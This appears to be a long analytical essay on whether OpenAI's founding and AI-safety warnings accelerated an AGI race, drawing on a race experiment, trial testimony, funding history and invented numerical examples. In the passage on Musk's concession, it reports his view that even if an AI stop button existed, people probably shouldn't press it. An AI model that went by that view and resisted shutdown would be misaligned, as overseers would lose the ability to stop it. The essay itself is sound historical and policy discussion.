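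People in a recent experiment responded to their rivals, though not quite as the researchers expected. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a game of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. But unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

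Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was weaker.

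The experiment supports the idea that one careless developer makes others careless. It can't show what happens when a rival appears, because every player had a rival from the start. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

### The founders' case

OpenAI's founders thought that without a race, Google would win. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI when OpenAI was founded (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't share his fear of AI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his account of their argument. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than machines. Musk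 told the jury that this was why OpenAI existed, and that he had wanted "the opposite of Google", an open-source non-profit.

Page may well have said something like this, since Lovely heard about his views from several people. But Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". The insult also explains less than he claimed. The founders' emails focus much more on Hassabis than on Page, and Altman had his own reasons for proposing a laboratory.

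Google's monopoly is doubtful too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, evidence submitted before the trial showed that Musk and Altman wanted to be safer than Facebook as well as Google, so they evidently knew that Google had competition. But Google was far ahead in the pursuit of AGI because it owned DeepMind.

Musk could also say that he had tried other things first. He tried to stop the sale of DeepMind, and he says he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, told The Last Invention that Musk left the meeting thinking Obama wouldn't do much about existential risk. Altman has a weaker claim to have run out of options, because he proposed the laboratory to Musk only about twelve weeks after calling for regulation on his blog.

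The founders' strongest argument is that one laboratory in sole control of AGI would be dangerous even if it could make the technology safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind alone would have a 70% chance of keeping AGI under control, and that whoever then ran it would have a 30% chance of abusing that power. The chance of a good outcome would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If a second laboratory cut the risk of abuse to 10%, the chance of control could fall to 54% and the chance of a good outcome would still be about 49% (0.54 × 0.9).

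So the founders were right to launch OpenAI only if competition would reduce the chance of control by less than about a fifth. Yudkowsky thinks competition would eliminate most of that chance. The founders also had to assume that OpenAI wouldn't produce a dictator, but within two years Sutskever and Brockman were warning Musk that he might become one.

### What Hassabis might have done with a lead

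Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an account in June 2025 that supports both sides. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he said Hassabis had planned to build AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. He said Musk, Altman and Sutskever wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI, because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power.

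The plan makes sense in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. But Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its launch, and the emails he cited show what its founders feared about Hassabis, not what he intended. Windows Central reports that Kokotajlo claimed Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", but it quotes him saying only that the founders didn't want to "concentrate power so much on Demis' hands".

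Hassabis did sound cautious in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, when he said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls that Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He probably would have used a lead to be more careful, but Google owned DeepMind, so the decision wasn't entirely his. OpenAI's founders had good reason to doubt that Google would wait if Hassabis asked it to.

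### The world without OpenAI

A race here means competition in which developers take less care because they fear that someone else will finish first. Founding a rival laboratory starts a race if there would otherwise have been none, and speeds one up if it would have happened later anyway.

Companies were already competing over AI in 2015, but mostly on speech recognition, image search and advertising. DeepMind was unusual in pursuing AGI. The Last Invention describes how few people in technology then believed that AGI was coming soon, and how OpenAI brought many of them together, both those who feared it and those who were eager for it. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI mattered. Facebook and Baidu competed with DeepMind for staff, but OpenAI competed with it to build AGI.

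But the technology didn't depend on OpenAI. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. It lets a program relate each word in a passage to all the others, and it suits training on many chips. The idea of making such models much bigger wasn't purely OpenAI's either, since Amodei had worked on the effects of scale at Baidu before he joined. Computing power was also getting cheaper every year, so an experiment that only Google could afford in 2017 would have been within reach of many companies a few years later.

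Somebody would probably have combined these things, but it could have taken much longer. If, without OpenAI, there had been a 25% chance each year that another well-funded group would set out to build AGI in competition with DeepMind, the average wait would have been four years. At 50% it would have been two years, and at 10%, ten. Nobody knows the right figure, and people who argue that someone else would have done it rarely say when.

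OpenAI may have made the most difference by releasing ChatGPT. Google had described a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had let only limited groups try it. Google had reasons for caution besides safety, including a search business to protect. It hurried to release its own chatbot after ChatGPT's success.

Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. That could mean they were about to build them anyway, in which case OpenAI sped up progress by only a few months. Or they may have caught up quickly because OpenAI had shown them what worked. The release of ChatGPT fits the second explanation better, because Google already had the technology and changed its mind about using it.

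China would very likely have joined the race regardless of what OpenAI did. Baidu had a serious laboratory by 2015, and in July 2017, a year before the first GPT model, the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies now cite China as the rival they must beat, as OpenAI's founders once cited Google. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people at AI companies plan to build superintelligence before China does and then "beat China".

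The race would therefore probably have happened without OpenAI, but OpenAI brought it forward, perhaps by a few years, and made the competition more openly about AGI.

### Does a few years' difference matter?

Yudkowsky sees lost time as most of the harm. In 2023, Alexander wrote that forecasts on the site Metaculus had recently put superintelligence at about 2043, which would have given alignment researchers twenty years. After OpenAI's advances, the forecast was 2031, leaving them eight. Alexander called this "burning timeline" and wrote that OpenAI had "murdered" the earlier plan of letting DeepMind go slowly and get things right.

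The twelve-year change is a poor measure of what OpenAI did, though. Forecasters who see a surprising result may realise that superintelligence was always closer than they thought, in which case nobody has lost any time. Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

He also set out three reasons why faster progress early on might be worth it:

- Researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones. A careful laboratory might therefore hurry now and spend its lead later, when the systems are dangerous enough to be worth studying.
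- If research stopped while computers kept improving, a later discovery might turn a slightly superhuman AI into a vastly superhuman one almost at once. Steady research leaves less room for such a jump, since buying more computers is slow and easy to notice.
- An early accident might frighten governments and laboratories into cooperating while there was still time.

Alexander doubted all three. A lead is useful only to a laboratory that can keep it, and OpenAI's rivals kept catching up. The alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. He also thought the whole scheme relied on companies and governments later behaving much better than they did at the time.

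Later events have supported the argument about accidents more than the argument about leads. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of warning he had described, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some members of Congress called for more regulation afterwards. But OpenAI no longer had a clear lead that it could use to slow down. The accident helped start a discussion about slowing down in which every company needed assurances about several others.

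### Is DeepMind open to the same charge?

DeepMind's founders also set up a company to build something they thought dangerous, and its sale to Google helped lead to OpenAI. If OpenAI's founders are to blame for responding to DeepMind, DeepMind's founders deserve some blame for prompting that response.

DeepMind also did a lot to draw attention to AGI as a prize, above all with AlphaGo's 2016 victory at the board game Go. According to The Last Invention, OpenAI had made little real progress in its first months when DeepMind "thundered back onto the public stage".

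The main difference between founding DeepMind and founding OpenAI is that the first laboratory to pursue AGI has nobody to race. DeepMind could have gone slowly as long as nobody else pursued AGI, but OpenAI's founders knew they were joining a competition. One person who thought OpenAI's launch was harmful said in the 2021 debate that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On that view, the fault lies in entering as a competitor, and the same criticism could be made of Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

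But DeepMind's founders could hardly expect to have AGI to themselves, and a plan that depended on nobody else noticing their success wasn't very safe. They have a defence similar to OpenAI's, since much of the excitement about deep learning came from elsewhere. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, including Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies started hiring researchers who knew the method. Even without DeepMind, some of those companies would probably have turned to AGI eventually.

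### Musk's concession

Musk used to regret leaving OpenAI more than founding it. In May 2023 he called himself a "huge idiot" for letting it go (Berger, 2023, *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT, saying he's a 'huge idiot'*). That July, four months after calling for a six-month pause in AI development, he announced xAI. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, noted that he had never before pursued AI on his own.

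In July 2026 he went further in an interview with *The Economist*, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly", and that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI and become the leader. These events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", he said, "which wasn't really my intention." The transcript mistakenly attributes this passage to the interviewer. He recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so he wasn't reacting to it.

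People are usually somewhat more believable when they admit to causing harm. Musk had warned about AI for years, so he was conceding that his best-known attempt to reduce the danger had brought it closer. He is also a good source on his own intentions.

But Musk had reasons to say it. He owned a competing laboratory and had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months before. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on his latest quarrel with Altman ten days before the interview appeared. Musk also likes to take credit for OpenAI. At the trial he said that he was the only one who could get Microsoft's chief executive to pick up the phone. If he claims to have made OpenAI successful, he must accept some responsibility for what it did, so he gave up less by making the concession than it seems.

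It also helped him justify xAI. "All roads lead to acceleration," he told *The Economist*, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". He still thought AI might wipe out humanity, but said even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it.

The charge depends on what Google, Facebook or Baidu would have done without OpenAI, and Musk has no special knowledge of that. His two claims are also in tension. If AI would have sped up whatever he did, founding OpenAI made little difference and he had much less to confess.

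## Did the safety movement's own warnings feed the race?

Altman has given Yudkowsky much of the credit for the race, which Yudkowsky blames on OpenAI's founders. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had been "critical in the decision to start openai", and had helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was far outside the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming foolish. Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces most of the post.

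Yudkowsky said he couldn't know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a Bloomberg newsletter. Two months before the post, Yudkowsky told Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If so, Yudkowsky influenced Altman mainly through his writing and other people.

Altman is well placed to say why he started OpenAI, but he had a reason to needle one of its harshest critics. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at Yudkowsky's non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2026 that the story was "a myth that propagates because it's funny" and because Altman is good at spreading narratives that help him. Bensinger doesn't think MIRI sped up AI on balance. He says fear of doing so has constrained everything he has written in his 13 years there.

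### From a mailing list to Peter Thiel

The philosopher Émile Torres made the case against Yudkowsky and his allies in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* in 2024. The earliest link Torres describes is SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001. Its subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. Legg wrote to the list years before DeepMind existed, and he later commented on LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky founded in about 2009.

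But the young Yudkowsky wanted to build AGI himself, as Kevin Roose recounts in a 2025 New York Times profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, and a list about accelerating the Singularity was hardly a warning. He concluded only later that making AGI friendly would be difficult, if not impossible. If he influenced Legg in those early years, it was probably more through enthusiasm for AGI than through warnings about it. Legg also had other sources. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that in about 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he had formed his views on when AGI would arrive.

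Mallaby writes that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety, which is better evidence that talk of danger helped create DeepMind.

The link to DeepMind's first funding is stronger. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Torres, Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion afterwards and asked him to fund DeepMind, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Roose reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel.

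Thiel's money would have been hard to replace, because the idea of AGI confused most investors in 2010. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. It is less clear that fear influenced Thiel's decision, since the summit also advertised AGI's benefits. In September 2025 he told a private audience that a modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg (Gizmodo). His views may have changed in fifteen years, but he had known Yudkowsky's arguments since at least 2006, and had funded him, without concluding that anyone should stop.

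Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, more clearly invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI. Torres writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Tallinn that AGI might be an existential risk, and dates his investment to 2011. Tallinn has since said that he joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the $400 million that Google reportedly paid, his stake would have been worth about $4 million. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, so he helped fund both DeepMind and the organisation whose open letter DeepMind's founders signed.

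Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticise this, but argues that prominent AI founders could easily raise the money elsewhere. That was probably true of Anthropic, in which he invested in 2021, but the argument is much less convincing for DeepMind ten years earlier.

### What Bostrom's book did to Musk and Altman

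Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, two years after Hassabis had alarmed Musk, so it couldn't have started Musk's worries. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince Musk too. If Hassabis, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all gave Musk similar warnings, he might have acted as he did even if one of them had kept quiet.

Altman's case is less clear. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he recalled that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he said he wanted to start an AGI effort. If he remembered the year correctly, he wanted to build AGI before he published his warnings about it in early 2015. The timing of those posts is then weaker evidence that his concern was disinterested. It also suggests that Bostrom gave him a reason to build AGI safely when he already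 wanted to build it. But Altman was recalling this ten years later, and in his May 2015 email to Musk he was still asking whether the project was a good idea.

Altman has also said that he and his co-founders came "very close to not starting OpenAI", and that the decision was "kind of coin flippy" throughout 2015 (Barchart). A small influence can settle a decision that close, so Yudkowsky's writing may well have been critical, as Altman said. But Musk's money and Sutskever's willingness to leave Google may have been critical too. Saying that any of several people could have changed the outcome is a much weaker claim than saying that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else.

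Keach Hagey features Yudkowsky prominently at the start of *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. The Washington Free Beacon's review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field of AGI. That gives him too much credit, or too much blame, because researchers had been trying to build machines with human-level intelligence since the 1950s.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

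In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, a little under a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI's non-profit raised in donations. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

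Bensinger recalls that when MIRI expressed doubts about OpenAI, people privately defended such support by saying it was crucial to back Altman and Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy. OpenAI was also short of cash, so funders had a chance to buy seats on its board. Bensinger now calls the grant a disaster, and he was writing during a quarrel with Open Philanthropy's defenders, but his recollection fits the fear of Hassabis in OpenAI's emails. People who worried about AI had helped to fund DeepMind, and distrust of DeepMind then gave others with the same worry a reason to fund its rival.

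The board seat did bring some influence. Karnofsky was reportedly irritated by the for-profit plan in 2017, which gave Altman a financial reason to keep OpenAI a charity for a while longer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and was one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023. His quick return showed that their power to remove him was only formal.

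Open Philanthropy's grant probably didn't speed up OpenAI's research much. Microsoft's first investment, two years later, was more than thirty times as large. Open Philanthropy's approval may have mattered more than its money, because it signaled to people worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work.

### How far the charge goes

Torres thinks there would probably be no AGI race without the people who warned about AGI, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described a milder version of this view in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. It concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Berger said the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists'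 concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to accelerate AI overall. Berger didn't say that Nielsen was right, but he said he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with the possibility.

Nielsen's claim fits OpenAI better than DeepMind, because effective altruism had barely begun when DeepMind was founded in 2010. The people who helped DeepMind then belonged to Yudkowsky's circle. Torres's claim is too strong for both companies, since deep learning and cheaper computers would probably have led some large company to pursue AGI anyway.

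The warnings also drew talented people into the field, and some of them advanced it. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher, describes how Dario Amodei pushed to build larger language models at OpenAI partly because he thought they would help alignment research. Safety researchers there also trained models on human feedback, and people preferred one such model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Christiano doubts that this method was very important to ChatGPT. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations.

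The former researcher isn't sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but objects to "pessimization", the essay's term for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. The researcher also once voted down a post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably out of fear that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI, and now regrets it.

The best defence of the warnings is that silence might have been worse. Suppose, with invented dates, that without the warnings AGI would have arrived in 2035, and nobody would have studied how to control it until chatbots began to misbehave in 2023. Researchers would have had twelve years. If the warnings brought AGI forward to 2030 but started the research in 2005, researchers would have had twenty-five. This comparison overstates the benefit, since for most of the extra years only a handful of people were doing the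 research, on machines that didn't exist yet. Even so, Amodei and Christiano could hardly have joined a safety effort in 2016 if nobody had argued for one.

### How a warning can attract builders

Bostrom had described the general problem before he wrote his book, in a 2011 paper, "Information Hazards", which used the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Anyone who argues that a machine could outwit humanity has to argue first that such a machine is possible.

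An honest warning about AGI can lead someone to start the kind of laboratory it was meant to discourage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose starting an AGI laboratory would take 5 units of a founder's money and effort. He values success at 100 and a catastrophe at −100. At first he thinks the laboratory has a 1% chance of reaching AGI, and he hasn't considered the danger. The attempt is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 to him, less than the 5 units it would take, so he doesn't start the laboratory.

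Then he reads a persuasive book. He now thinks the laboratory has a 10% chance of reaching AGI, and that AGI would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The attempt is worth

0.1 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) = 6,

so he goes ahead. If the danger is *d*, the attempt is worth 10 × (1 − 2*d*), and the book will put him off only if it convinces him that *d* is above 25%.

He is even harder to deter if he thinks someone else would otherwise build AGI with the same risk. The catastrophe would be just as likely without him, so he stops counting it against his own project. If a rival's success is worth nothing to him, the attempt is worth 10 × (1 − *d*), and he gives up only if the danger exceeds 50%. Altman was in roughly this position in May 2015, when he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.

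The same book would affect a founder who already gave the laboratory a 10% chance differently. He would learn only about the danger, so the value of the attempt would fall from 10 to 6. A warning is therefore most likely to speed up a technology when its audience doesn't yet believe the technology is possible. That was true of most investors in 2010 and is true of very few now.

### Which warnings slow a technology down

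It also matters whether people fear the technology itself or fear that someone else will have it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American research that became the Manhattan Project. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked biologists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be hazardous no matter who did the work. Scientists largely complied, and most of the work resumed under safety rules.

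Altman's and Bostrom's arguments about indifferent machines resemble Berg's warning. But Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, and the founders' private fear of Hassabis was much closer to Einstein's fear of Germany. Berg also had an easier task, since he was asking a small profession to wait and could say which experiments he meant, which nobody could have done for AI research in 2015.

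The warnings of 2014–2017 did little to slow AI. The open letter of January 2015 called for more research but not for a halt. Blunter warnings since then have done little to slow it either. In 2023 Yudkowsky began telling the general public that nobody should build superintelligence at all, and was surprised that people listened. TIME (2023) reports that his article calling for a complete halt came up at a White House press briefing. No leading laboratory halted. Roose concluded in 2025 that nothing Yudkowsky's followers had done in the technology industry had slowed AI's progress. Roose also regularly met employees of top AI companies who said that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, written to teach people to reason better, had inspired their choice of career.

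There is more evidence that the warnings affected what people in the industry are willing to support. The July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI research, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in his newsletter, had 1,134 signatories by the 28th. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, companies founded by people who had taken the earlier warnings seriously. But by then the signatories could see how capable AI had become, so the older arguments about danger can't fully explain their support. The statement also asked governments to help develop the tools for a slowdown, which didn't commit any of the signatories' employers to slowing down.
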